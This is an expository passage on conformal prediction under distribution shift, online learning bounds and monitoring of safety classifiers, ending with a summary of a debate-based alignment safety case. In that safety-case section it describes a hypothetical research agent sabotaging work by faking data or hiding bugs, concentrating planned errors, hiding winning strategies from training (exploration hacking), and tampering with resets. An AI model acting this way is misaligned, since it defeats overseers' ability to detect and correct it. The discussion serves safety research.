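The split method can't use the calibration examples for training. The full method, also called transductive conformal prediction, uses every labelled example for both training and calibration. For each possible answer to a new question, the developer adds the question to the labelled data with that answer attached, retrains the model on the combined data, and scores every example. The answer goes into the prediction set if the new example's score is among the smallest 90%.

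One of the answers the developer tries is correct. With that answer, the model has trained on all n + 1 examples, and they are exchangeable, so the ranking argument applies again. The training method must ignore the order of the examples, because otherwise it could treat the last one differently.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, note that full conformal prediction often, but not always, gives more precise predictions, and that it requires a great deal of computation. With ten possible answers per question, 1,000 new questions require 10,000 training runs, which is infeasible for a large language model.

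In conformal prediction, "inductive" and "transductive" describe two procedures. The inductive, or split, method derives a general rule, the threshold, and applies it to later inputs, while the transductive, or full, method repeats its calculation for each input. Elsewhere in learning theory, the words describe whether a guarantee covers future inputs from a distribution or a particular batch. The two conformal methods hardly differ in that sense, because both guarantee 90% coverage for one new exchangeable example and neither limits the number of misses in a particular batch.

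### Weighting the old examples after a shift

After a shift, the new score is no longer equally likely to have every rank. For covariate shift, Tibshirani and colleagues correct this by weighting each calibration score by the density ratio Q(x)/P(x), the same ratio that corrects the error rate of an old test. The new input also gets a weight, and its score is treated as infinite. The threshold is the smallest score such that the calibration scores up to and including it hold at least 90% of the total weight.

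Tibshirani and colleagues tested this weighting on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. They fitted a linear regression to a quarter of the data, calibrated on another quarter, and tested on the rest, repeating this for 5,000 random splits. The ordinary method covered 90.2% of the test cases. When they resampled the test cases to create a covariate shift, coverage fell to 82.2%, and weighting with the true ratios raised it to 90.8%. The weighted method's coverage varied more from split to split than the ordinary method's did without a shift, because unequal weights reduce the effective number of calibration examples.

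The new input's own weight protects against the failure described earlier, in which a format common in new messages never occurs in the old test. If one old message in 100,000 had the format and 20% of new messages do, a new message in this format has a weight of 20,000. By comparison, 10,000 calibration messages without the format have a combined weight of about 8,000. Because the new message holds 71% of the total weight, the combined weight of the calibration scores can't reach 90%, and the set contains every answer, which makes it useless but avoids false confidence.

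This correction requires accurate density ratios and a pure covariate shift. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes a similar correction for label shift. The deployment distribution must also not depend on the labelled data, according to *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024). Spammers who study a filter's decisions and adapt to them would violate this condition.

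Barber and colleagues allow for shifts of unknown form. The operator chooses a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each calibration example in advance, usually giving recent examples more. Let dᵢ be the total variation distance between the distribution of example i and that of the new one, counting both inputs and answers. If the examples are independent,

coverage ≥ 90% − 2·(w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ) / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ).

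Suppose a change in traffic moves the distribution by 19 points, and 900 of 1,000 calibration messages come from before the change. With equal weights, coverage could fall by as much as 34 points. Giving each old message a weight of 0.01 lowers this limit to about 3 points, but the threshold then depends almost entirely on the 100 recent messages. Giving every message a weight of zero removes the loss completely, but every prediction set then contains every possible answer.

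The same formula covers gradual drift. If the distribution moves by at most 0.01 points per message and each message gets 99% of the weight of the next one, the coverage loss is at most about 2 points. The bound also holds under concept shift, because the distances between distributions can include changes in the correct answers. The operator usually can't measure these distances and has to choose weights based on a rough idea of how fast things change. Barber and colleagues also prove a tighter version that compares only the distributions of scores, so changes in features that the model ignores don't affect the bound. On Australian electricity data, the ordinary method's coverage fell far below the 90% target for a long stretch, while the weighted method's coverage stayed close to it.

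### Changing a language model's settings

A developer can break exchangeability by changing the system, even if the inputs stay the same, because the threshold applies to one system's scores. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, changed two common settings, quantisation and temperature. Quantisation stores a model's parameters with fewer bits to save memory, and temperature controls how strongly the model favours its most probable answers.

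In the earlier example, the threshold of 0.71 keeps any answer with a probability of at least 29% in the set. If the developer lowers the temperature from 1 to 0.5, the probabilities of 55%, 30%, 10% and 5% become about 75%, 22%, 2% and 1%. The second answer drops out of the set, although the model still ranks the answers in the same order.

Doula and Mühlhäuser tested eight small language models on four benchmarks with fixed answer options. They combined three levels of quantisation with four temperatures, for twelve configurations. The table shows coverage averaged over the eight models at 4-bit quantisation and a temperature of 0.5. The target coverage was 90%.

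| Benchmark | Calibrated with the same settings | Average of the 11 other settings | Worst of the 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (difficult exam questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 (sorting text by topic) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

On the fourth benchmark, which tests whether a model picks the right function on a phone, the average effect was within a few points. Nine of the eleven mismatched configurations also differed in temperature, so the averages don't isolate the effect of quantisation. The size of the drop was hard to predict from the settings, and some mismatches raised coverage above the target.

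A developer who has kept the calibration questions can rerun the model on them with its new settings and recompute the threshold without new labels. If the settings in use are unknown, the developer can compute a threshold for each of the twelve configurations and use the highest. Doula and Mühlhäuser found that this restored coverage in nearly all cases but made the sets larger.

### Adjusting the sets as answers arrive

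If the correct answer becomes known after each prediction, the system can correct its own coverage. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed 10% miss rate in the threshold rule with a level αₜ that changes at every step t. The update is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ·(0.1 − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the set missed the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With γ = 0.005, each miss lowers the level by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger. Each hit raises it by 0.0005, which makes the next set smaller. One miss therefore cancels out nine hits.

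Once the level drops below 0, the set includes every answer, so it can't miss and the level rises again. Once the level exceeds 1, the set is empty, so it must miss and the level falls. The level therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates shows that the total change in the level is γ times the difference between the misses allowed at 10% and the actual misses. Because the level can only move so far, the number of misses can't stray far from 10%. For a starting level α₁ and T steps,

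|average miss rate − 10%| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

With γ = 0.005 and a starting level of 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.905/(0.005·T). After 10,000 steps, the bound is 1.8 percentage points, so the average miss rate must lie between 8.2% and 11.8%. After 1,000 steps, it is 18 points, which allows a miss rate of up to 28%. A step size of 0.05 would reduce the bound at 1,000 steps to 1.9 points, but the sets would fluctuate much more. Three misses in a row from the starting level would make the next set include everything.

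This is an online guarantee, so it holds for any sequence of inputs and answers. It still holds if the operator retrains the model or changes the scores at every step, because the proof uses only the record of hits and misses.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks, comparing it with a version that kept the level fixed at 0.1. They plotted four stocks on which the fixed version clearly failed, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive version kept coverage, averaged over two-year windows, near 90% for these four and performed well on the other eight.

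### What an average leaves open

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the ordinary one, since coverage holds only on average over the stream. A system that returns all possible answers nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time has exactly 90% coverage, even if it ignores the questions. The proof relies on both full and empty sets to keep the level within its range.

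Average coverage can also hide poor coverage for a group of people or a type of input. If the prediction sets always miss the true answer for 5% of inputs and contain it for 94.7% of the rest, overall coverage is still about 90%. Ordinary conformal prediction has the same weakness, unless developers calibrate separately for groups they have identified beforehand.

Misses may also come in bursts. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *PromptShift-CRC*, point out that the number of excess misses in any stretch of prompts equals the fall in the level divided by γ. With γ = 0.02, a fall of 0.24 over 120 prompts means 12 excess misses, which raises the miss rate from 10% to 20%. In their simulations, online methods missed close to 10% of the time overall, but their miss rate in the worst stretch of 120 prompts averaged 16% to 23%, depending on the method.

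To test whether a better choice of calibration examples would help, PromptShift-CRC gives more weight to past prompts that resemble the current one and relies on recent prompts when none are similar. It also uses the adaptive update, so the long-run bound is the same for any weights.

On five simulated streams with 30 runs each, a threshold fixed at the start had only 33% coverage. PromptShift-CRC missed 9.0% of the time in the 150 steps after each shift, compared with 21.4% without the update. The adaptive method with equal weights on a short window of recent prompts did about as well, at 8.8%.

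The results on real outputs were similar. Opoku and Banahene had the language model GPT-2 continue 4,000 prompts and measured how toxic the continuations were. They arranged the prompts in several orders, including blocks of increasing or decreasing toxicity. After a change of block, a fixed threshold missed 14.4% of the time, PromptShift-CRC 9.5%, and the equal-weight method between 9.3% and 10.0%, depending on the window. At equal average thresholds, the weights changed the miss rate by at most 0.2 percentage points in any of the eight real-data settings in their main comparison. The main benefit was not having to choose a window, since the best one varied between streams. An existing method that combines several step sizes did as well or better in most settings.

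One of their tests also shows that a system can meet its target and still be of little use. A small language model answered 60.5% of 2,565 exam questions correctly. The system sent a question for review whenever the threshold on the model's risk of error exceeded 0.5. The threshold had to be close to 1 to reach 90% coverage, so the system sent at least 99.9% of the questions for review.

Like Rejectron's error limit, coverage measures mistakes as a share of all inputs, not of the answers that a system gives by itself. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that choose from a list of options, in ten environments with shifted data. The target was that at most 10% of the given answers would be wrong. When the models answered only if the conformal set contained a single option, they exceeded this limit in 9 to 14 of 27 tests. When they used a threshold calibrated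 for that error rate, on a score trained to predict mistakes, they exceeded it in only 3 to 5, but even then no guarantee covered the new environments.

The adaptive update also needs correct answers soon after the predictions. Answers can arrive late, for example when a hospital has to wait for a sepsis diagnosis. If the delay is 200 predictions, a sudden change can cause 200 misses before the system reacts. If the operator learns the answers only for cases that staff reviewed, such as a platform's flagged prompts, the bound applies only to those cases.

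### Adapting safety classifiers without labels

Operators of safety classifiers rarely get correct labels in real time. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested what operators can do with unlabelled prompts. The study used two small classifiers with 86 million parameters each and two larger ones, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. A monitor compared the distribution of the last 100 or 200 scores with a reference sample and raised an alarm if they differed too much.

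Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones, such as paraphrased harmful requests, known jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards), or harmful prompts with a computer-generated suffix. The 800 runs covered five kinds of shift, 20 random seeds and two window lengths. The monitor raised an alarm in every run. In 694 runs (86.8%), it did so after the shift and raised no alarm on a matching stream without a shift. With the shorter window, the average delay was about 40 prompts.

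These figures make detection look easier than it would be in practice. Most of the shifted prompts were harmful and all the earlier ones harmless, so the monitor had to detect a large change in the mix of labels. The study didn't measure whether the classifiers had become less accurate. Harmless traffic can also set off the alarm. One classifier's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% on a mixture of ordinary chats, code and creative writing, because the reference sample came from a single source.

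After an alarm, the system tried to restore 90% coverage by weighting the calibration examples by their density ratios. It estimated these ratios as described earlier, with a second classifier that distinguished old prompts from new ones using the safety classifier's internal representation of each prompt. For three of the four safety classifiers, this representation had so many dimensions that the second classifier separated old and new prompts perfectly. Every calibration example then got the minimum weight of 0.1, and because equal weights change almost nothing, the correction silently failed.

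Compressing the representation to 32 dimensions raised coverage on the jailbreak prompts from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Leong did not test this on the other kinds of shift.

The experiment departs from the method of Tibshirani and colleagues in two important ways. The calibration prompts were all harmless and the shifted ones all counted as harmful, so the change was not a pure covariate shift and no guarantee applied. The system also gave every new prompt a weight of 1 instead of its own density ratio, which removed a protection against unfamiliar prompts. In the original method, a prompt that looks entirely new would have had the maximum weight of 10, against a total of 30 for the 300 calibration examples. Because it would have held a quarter of the combined weight, the set would have contained both labels and a person would have had to decide.

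### Alarms with a controlled false-alarm rate

A monitor that runs a new test every day, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, is almost certain to raise one within a year. Conformal martingales control the false-alarm rate over the whole period rather than for each test.

The monitor turns each new score into a p-value, the share of scores seen so far that are at least as extreme. If the data are exchangeable and the monitor breaks ties at random, these p-values are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1. After a shift, small values usually become more common. The monitor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that each new p-value will be small. A common bet multiplies the stake by 0.3·p^(−0.7), which is about 7.5 for p = 0.01 and about 0.5 for p = 0.5. Averaged over evenly spread p-values, this factor is 1, so without a shift the bets are fair and the stake is what is called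 a martingale.

By Ville's inequality, a fair game has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20. Raising an alarm when the stake reaches 20 therefore keeps the monitor's chance of a false alarm to at most 5%, however long it runs. Two p-values of 0.01 in a row would take the stake from 1 to about 57.

But during a long quiet period, most bets lose a little and the stake shrinks towards zero, so a later shift takes longer to detect. Leong avoided this by starting a new bet at every step, running 50 at a time, and raising the alarm threshold to compensate. This gave false alarms in at most 1% of unshifted streams, but the guarantee no longer covers long periods, because new bets keep starting. The martingale also sometimes detected shifts much less often than the simpler monitor. When 20% of the prompts came from a simulated shift, it detected the shift in 13% of streams for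 Llama Guard, compared with 97% for the simpler monitor.

The scores can change without the system getting worse. To detect only harmful shifts, an operator who has labels can bet directly on mistakes. If an error rate of up to 10% is acceptable, the monitor can multiply its stake by 2.8 after each mistake and by 0.8 after each correct answer. At an error rate of exactly 10%, the average factor is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the bet is fair, and at lower rates the stake tends to shrink. If the error rate rises to 30%, the stake typically reaches 20 after about 20 labelled inputs. The false-alarm guarantee holds as long as the chance of a mistake, given everything that has happened so far, never exceeds 10%.

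Leong describes WATCH, a 2025 method by Prinster and colleagues, as using weighted conformal martingales to detect changes while adapting to covariate shift. The weights are density ratios, so if only the mix of inputs changes and the ratios are accurate, the p-values stay evenly spread and WATCH raises no alarm. Under a concept shift, reweighting can't fully correct the p-values, and the stake can grow. The false-alarm guarantee therefore depends on accurate density ratios, but the ratios failed for three of the four safety classifiers.

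## Retraining during deployment: the safety case based on debate

When a monitor raises an alarm, someone still has to repair the system. An online learner repairs itself by updating each time it receives the correct answer. Adaptive conformal prediction updates only one number, but a learner can update the whole rule it uses to answer, and the guarantee is then a limit on its mistakes.

Paul Christiano's *Online guarantees and AI control* compares two kinds of guarantee. Both measure a predictor against the best fixed predictor in some class, such as all linear classifiers or all strategies a living person could carry out. Under a batch guarantee, a predictor trained on enough examples does almost as well as the best in the class on a new example from the same distribution. Under an online guarantee, the predictor's total performance on any sequence of examples is close to that of the best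 in the class.

Christiano prefers the online guarantee because it makes no assumption about the distribution. He thinks it is almost as easy to achieve as the batch guarantee, which he considers more or less impossible to apply rigorously in practice because data collected after training usually follow a different distribution.

### Regret with a million candidates

If one candidate is perfect, regret (the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed candidate) is the number of mistakes. The majority vote described earlier, known as the halving algorithm, then makes at most 20 mistakes with 2²⁰ (about a million) candidate filters. This bound is only eleven higher than with 1,000 candidates, because each mistake eliminates at least half of those remaining.

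If no candidate is perfect, halving may eliminate all of them, so the learner reduces their influence gradually instead. Every candidate starts with a weight of 1. For each message, the learner picks a candidate at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and gives that candidate's answer. Once the correct answer is known, the learner multiplies the weight of every candidate that was wrong by e^(−η), where η is a small number. With N candidates, T messages and η = √(8·ln N/T), the learner's expected number of mistakes exceeds the best candidate's by at most

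√(T·ln N / 2).

For a million messages and about a million candidates, η is about 0.0105, so a candidate loses about 1% of its weight with each mistake. The learner makes at most about 2,630 more mistakes than the best filter, or 0.26% of the messages. If the best filter is wrong about 2% of the messages, the learner is wrong about at most roughly 2.26%. For 10,000 messages, the limit on extra mistakes rises to about 2.6% of the messages.

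The proof tracks the total weight, which starts at N. If the learner errs on a message with probability p, then a share p of the weight is on wrong candidates, and the update multiplies the total by at most e^(−ηp + η²/8). After T messages the total is at most N·e^(−ηL + η²T/8), where L is the learner's expected number of mistakes. The total is also at least e^(−ηL*), the weight of the best candidate after its L* mistakes. Taking logarithms gives L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8. The chosen η makes the two terms equal, at about 1,316 mistakes each.

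The random choice matters because an opponent who could predict every answer the learner gives could make every one wrong. If one candidate always says "wanted" and another always says "unwanted", the better of the two is right at least half the time, so a learner that is always wrong would have large regret. The bound therefore requires the correct answer to each message to be fixed before the learner makes its random choice.

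This guarantee still holds under tuning, because it covers a learner that changes after every answer. The proof allows only the algorithm's own tuning, so it no longer applies if a developer also adjusts the weights by hand. The guarantee also holds under concept shift, but it may then be weak. If the operator decides halfway through the year that newsletters are unwanted, any fixed filter that treats all newsletters alike will be wrong about roughly half of them, and the bound allows the learner to do as badly.

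### What it is worth to know the inputs in advance

Counting candidates doesn't work for infinite classes. Suppose each message has a score between 0 and 1, and the correct filter blocks everything above some unknown cut-off. An adversary sends a message with a score of 0.5. If the learner lets it through, the adversary declares it unwanted, which puts the cut-off below 0.5, and next sends a message with a score of 0.25. If the learner blocks it, the adversary declares it wanted and next sends one with a score of 0.75. By always choosing the midpoint of the remaining range, the adversary can force a mistake on every message, and some cut-off still fits all the answers. But these filters have a VC dimension of 1, so they are easy to learn from random draws from P.

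The Littlestone dimension, which Nick Littlestone introduced in 1987, measures how many mistakes an adversary can force in this way. It is defined using a tree of inputs in which the correct answer to each input determines which one comes next. The dimension is the largest number of levels such a tree can have if every possible series of answers along it fits some rule in the class. (The VC dimension also requires all inputs on the same level to be identical, so it is never larger.) Littlestone proved that when some rule in the class is perfect, the best learner's worst-case number of mistakes equals this dimension, which is infinite for the cut-offs.

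The adversary's method fails if it has to announce all its inputs before the first prediction. *A Trichotomy for Transductive Online Learning* (Hanneke, Moran and Shafer, 2023) studies this setting, in which the learner receives the whole sequence of inputs in advance but still gets the correct answers one at a time. Its example is an airport that uses its flight schedule to predict, day by day, whether passport control will be busy. Suppose the filter is given all 10,000 scores in tonight's queue in advance. Cut-offs between the same two neighbouring scores give identical answers, so the filter has only 10,001 candidates to consider. The halving algorithm then makes at most 13 mistakes, whereas an adversary choosing the scores as it went along could force 10,000.

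Hanneke and colleagues prove that, as the number of inputs n grows, the worst-case number of mistakes follows one of three patterns. It equals n if the VC dimension is infinite, grows like the logarithm of n if the VC dimension is finite but the Littlestone dimension is infinite (as for the cut-offs), and stays below a constant if both are finite. A class with a VC dimension of 10 can label 10,000 known inputs in at most about 2,718¹⁰ ways, so halving makes at most 114 mistakes. When no rule is perfect, the regret for known inputs is of order √(VC dimension × n), up to a logarithmic factor.

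These figures don't account for the computation required. *Tradeoffs between Mistakes and ERM Oracle Calls* (2025) gives an algorithm that achieves the optimal number of mistakes by repeatedly checking whether any rule in the class fits a given set of answers. For a VC dimension of 10 and 10,000 inputs, the paper's upper bound on the number of checks is of order 10⁴⁴. No algorithm that makes n/20 or fewer checks on n inputs can guarantee an expected number of mistakes below n/20.

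For a class with finite Littlestone dimension d, knowing the inputs in advance may help a great deal or not at all. *Optimal Mistake Bounds for Transductive Online Learning* (Chase, Hanneke and colleagues, 2025) settled the 30-year-old question of how much it can help. For any class, an adversary can still force on the order of √d mistakes, and for some classes the learner can achieve that order. If d is 10,000, knowing the inputs might reduce the mistakes from 10,000 to the order of 100. It doesn't help if the class can label some set of d inputs in every possible way, because the adversary can announce those inputs and contradict the learner on each.

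Chase and colleagues illustrate the possible gain with a guessing game. A player guesses a number from 0 to 63 digit by digit and is told after each guess whether it was right. In binary, 53 is 110101, and an adversary can force six mistakes. If the number is written as 64 digits with a single 1 in the position that stands for 53, a player who always guesses 0 makes at most one mistake and learns just as much. The classes that benefit most from advance knowledge work in a similar way. Most inputs nearly always have the answer 0, so the learner can safely guess 0 on them and use the answers to narrow down the correct rule before it reaches the hard inputs.

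The learner gains nothing fundamental if the adversary fixes the sequence of inputs in advance but keeps it secret. The learner benefits from seeing the inputs, unlike in the batch setting, where seeing unlabelled test inputs makes no fundamental difference in the worst case unless the distribution shifts. Few operators know all their future inputs, but *Universal Multiclass Transductive Online Learning* (2026) also covers learners that know only the random process generating them.

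### The safety case sketch

All these bounds depend on the learner receiving the correct answers. When an AI system does research better than the people checking it, people may be unable to supply those answers. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, proposes a way to obtain good enough feedback and keep training on it during deployment. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one is a sketch because several parts depend on research that nobody has done yet, and Buhl, Pfau and colleagues don't think anyone could make a strong version of the argument with current techniques.

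The safety case based on debate concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, on tasks that would take people 5 to 15 days. The agent is somewhat better than humans at this work and might sabotage it, for example by faking data or hiding bugs in code.

The feedback comes from debate, a training method that Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue about whether an answer is right, a judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that a false answer is harder to defend than a true one against an equally capable opponent who looks for flaws. A complete argument may have too many steps for a person to check, so the debaters follow a single disputed branch down to a claim small enough to judge. In the planned version, one system breaks its answer into smaller claims, the other estimates how likely each is to be true,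 and a model that imitates human judges decides the outcome.

The safety case makes four key claims.

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible, so neither debater could gain much by changing its strategy.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a share ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training keeps its error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε, during deployment.
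4. In this deployment setting, an agent with an error rate of ε can't cause unacceptable harm.

The first claim fails if the agent deliberately avoids some winning strategies, such as counterarguments it is hiding from people, so that training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and say that nobody knows how to rule it out. One of their suggestions is to train one debater further while keeping the other fixed. If the fixed debater's reward hardly falls, it was probably not avoiding winning strategies.

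The second claim requires judges who make few systematic errors and arguments whose flaws the debaters can find. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters may know there is a mistake, but neither can locate it with a feasible amount of computation. The planned version of debate is meant to make such arguments a losing strategy, but only where small changes in the estimated probabilities don't alter the final answer. Experiments offer limited support. Debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information the judges lacked, but this benefit did not carry over to cases where they had little or no extra information.

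For the third claim, every answer or action by the agent is debated, for instance on whether it was the right next step. After every k steps, developers retrain the agent on the results, with the same reward as in the original training. If the research questions change, the debates change with them, so the argument does not depend on Q resembling P. Retraining is also supposed to correct an agent that behaved well in training only because it was in training.

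For the fourth claim, the agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, then sends out a research paper. The developers use the paper only if it passes several debates about whether it contains errors, and they reset the data centre after each run. Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error could be part of a coordinated plan, and ask whether there are enough errors to carry one out.

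Suppose a run has 1,000 actions and sabotage takes 50 bad ones. At an error rate of 1%, a run has 10 bad actions on average. Fifty in one run would be practically impossible if errors were independent, but an agent could plan its errors and concentrate them in a few runs. Over 100 runs, a 1% average allows 1,000 bad actions, enough to sabotage 20 runs. The limit ε therefore has to hold within each run, or retraining has to take effect before the fiftieth bad action. Resetting the data centre is meant to stop errors from building up across runs, but the agent could interfere with the reset, or copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating.

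### When the stakes are low enough

The fourth claim relies on a condition that Christiano defined in *low stakes alignment* (2021). A situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can cost, including its later consequences, if the system makes good decisions from then on. Let k be the delay before retraining takes effect, measured in decisions. The goal is that after T decisions, the total loss compared with an aligned system is at most of order

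ρ·k·√T.

Suppose a bad decision costs at most $10 and retraining takes effect after 100 decisions. The system can do up to $1,000 of damage before it changes. Over a million decisions, ignoring constants, the bound is $1 million, or $1 per decision, while a system that got everything wrong could cost $10 million. Over 100 million decisions, the bound rises to $10 million but falls to 10 cents per decision. The bound is lower than the worst case ρT only when T exceeds k², which here is 10,000 decisions.

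If one decision can cost $1 million, for example by leaking a customer database, the bound over a million decisions is $100 billion. Therefore ρk, the damage possible before retraining, must be small compared with everything at stake.

The derivation of the bound starts from a history in which every decision is good, then replaces the good decisions with the system's actual ones, one at a time and in order. The losses from the individual replacements add up to the total loss, and each is at most ρ. Limiting long-term harm therefore means limiting a sum of one-step losses, which is what regret bounds do. For a delay of one step, stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, has a regret of order ρ√T if the loss is convex, meaning that the average of two parameter settings never has a higher loss than the average of their losses.

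Neural networks don't have convex losses, so the bound is unproven for the systems that the safety case is about. Christiano expects something similar to hold if the comparison is with the best model that training can find, and says the experiments he knows of broadly fit this. His argument also assumes a perfect measure of how good each decision is. Buhl and colleagues allow for an imperfect one by adding a second term, giving a bound of order

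ρ·k·√T + ρ·ε′·T.

With ε′ at 1%, the second term in the $10 example is $100,000 after a million decisions. After 100 million decisions it is $10 million, which equals the first term, and beyond that it is the larger of the two. Further retraining doesn't reduce it, because the debates that failed to expose an error also provide the feedback for the next round.

### Trivial successes and important failures

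A limit on total loss lets a system make up for failures on important decisions by doing well on trivial ones. Christiano imagines a predictor that earns a point each time it predicts a trivial detail better than a human could, and uses up a point each time it gives a completely wrong answer to an important question.

Suppose a system makes a million predictions, of which 1,000 matter, and the best human strategy errs on 5% of both the important and the trivial ones, or 50,000 in all. If the system errs on 4% of the trivial predictions and on every important one, it makes 40,960 mistakes. Its regret is negative, so it satisfies any online guarantee relative to human strategies.

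As a partial remedy, Christiano proposes adding strategies that use the system itself to the comparison class. One of these would follow the system on trivial predictions and a human on important ones, making 40,010 mistakes. The system makes 950 more mistakes than this strategy, which is the best in the class, so its regret is positive. But with a million strategies in the class, the bound from the weighting method allows a regret of 2,630 over a million predictions, so it still doesn't rule out this behaviour. Christiano calls the remedy unsatisfying, though he also thinks it would be very unnatural for a predictor to behave this way.

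An operator can run a separate learner on only the important predictions, but must identify them before the system makes them. For 1,000 such predictions and a million candidates, the limit is 83 extra mistakes, or 8.3%. This rules out failing on all of them, but it is over thirty times the 0.26% limit for the full sequence.

Feedback can also be incomplete or late. If the learner can evaluate every candidate after each round, regret grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Christiano notes that regret typically grows in proportion to their number if the learner finds out only how well its own choice turned out, because it has to try each one. Feedback on research may take years. If the system makes a million decisions before anyone discovers a flawed result, k is a million, and the bound is no better than the worst case until the system has made a trillion decisions.

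Small decisions can also add up to serious harm if nobody understands them. Christiano describes a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. AI systems could still make things much worse if people could not tell what each piece was for. Each decision would be low-stakes, but retraining would not correct the system, because the feedback would not identify the harmful steps.

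### Mistakes that nobody can undo

The halving algorithm's guarantee of at most 20 mistakes is good enough for a spam filter but worthless where a single mistake could be fatal. Buhl and colleagues accept that their third and fourth claims fail when a few errors can cause great harm, and that the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably not be in low-stakes settings. They still think the sketch is useful, because carefully confined early systems could do the safety research that later ones need.

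The paper proposes two main ways to extend the argument to high stakes. The first is to have the agent propose many candidate actions and debate them before it carries any out, so that training corrects errors while they are still proposals. This should help with the third claim but not fully repair the fourth, according to the paper. The second is to reuse the methods that would detect exploration hacking. A method that finds situations in which the agent would answer differently could also produce training data that resemble deployment. The paper offers neither idea with much confidence. It is also an open question how far honest answers lead to safe actions.

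Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, change the objective instead. They point out that most online learning algorithms essentially try everything and see what works, which is unacceptable for a surgical robot. In their model, the payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent tries to maximise the product of the payoffs, which is the overall probability of avoiding catastrophe. An agent that is 99.99% safe at each step has an almost perfect average payoff, but over 10,000 steps it has a 63% chance of causing a catastrophe. Reducing that chance to 1% would require each step to be about 99.9999% safe.

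The agent can't learn these probabilities from experience because it never observes them. It can ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current situation. Regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. The aim is for total regret, not just the average per step, to approach zero as the number of steps grows. The agent should also ask for help in a shrinking share of steps.

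Plaut and colleagues prove that this is impossible in general. Even if the mentor is perfectly safe, an agent must either keep asking the mentor at a constant rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. They also give an algorithm that achieves both aims if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class with finite Littlestone dimension. A finite VC dimension is enough if the adversary can choose only the distribution each input is drawn from and can't concentrate it too heavily on any small region. This condition rules out the adversary in the cut-off example, who had to choose exact midpoints.

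Both the impossibility proof and the algorithm assume local generalization, which means that if the agent copies what the mentor did in a similar situation, the added risk is at most a constant times the distance between the two situations. The mentor's past actions are a safe guide only in situations close to those where the mentor acted, so the agent can use this distance to decide when to ask for help. The agent learns from each answer and needs less help over time, unlike a classifier that abstains but never changes.

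Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a later extension to agents whose actions permanently change their surroundings. The guarantee is weaker because only the average regret per step approaches zero. The main limitations he lists are that the algorithm has to measure similarity between situations perfectly, which is unrealistic, and that a mentor has to be available. His 2026 work with Liaw removes the need for a mentor by letting the agent fall back on a safe default action and explore only situations close to familiar ones. However, that result assumes that situations are drawn independently from a single distribution, the kind of assumption online guarantees were supposed to avoid.

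An agent with harmful aims could also choose not to ask. Plaut replies that the approach is meant for training, not for catching misbehaviour afterwards. An agent trained to be uncertain about its objective would have a reason to ask, because the answers would help it learn more about what people want.

In practice, the agent may not realise that it needs help. Plaut's group tested this in the video game CoinRun, with an agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. They let the agent hand over to a mentor when it seemed uncertain, but several established methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking at random. In one of the two best methods, the agent asked for help with a fixed probability at every step, so it was more likely to get help the longer it went without finding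 the coin. That worked only because running to the wrong place does no harm in this game.

Plaut and others tested a simpler option by telling 12 language models to quit a task if they could not rule out negative consequences. Across 144 simulated tasks involving software tools, the average safety score rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, and helpfulness fell by 0.03. Another language model assigned the scores, and the experiment did not test instructions that stressed safety without mentioning quitting.

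## Changing the weights after testing: test-time training and product updates

An online learner can change its weights after every answer without losing its guarantee, because its mistake bound applies to the update rule. A hold-out test evaluates a single set of weights, yet developers change their systems far more often than they collect new test data. They compare many versions on the same test set and update them after release, and some systems adjust their weights for each question.

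### Choosing among 1,000 versions

Suppose the developers of the message filter build 1,000 versions, test them all on the same 10,000 messages and release the one with the lowest measured error. The margin for a single version was 1.4 percentage points, but the released version needs a wider one because it may have scored best by luck. If all 1,000 versions had a true error rate of 2% and made their mistakes independently, the lowest measured rate would be about 1.6%.

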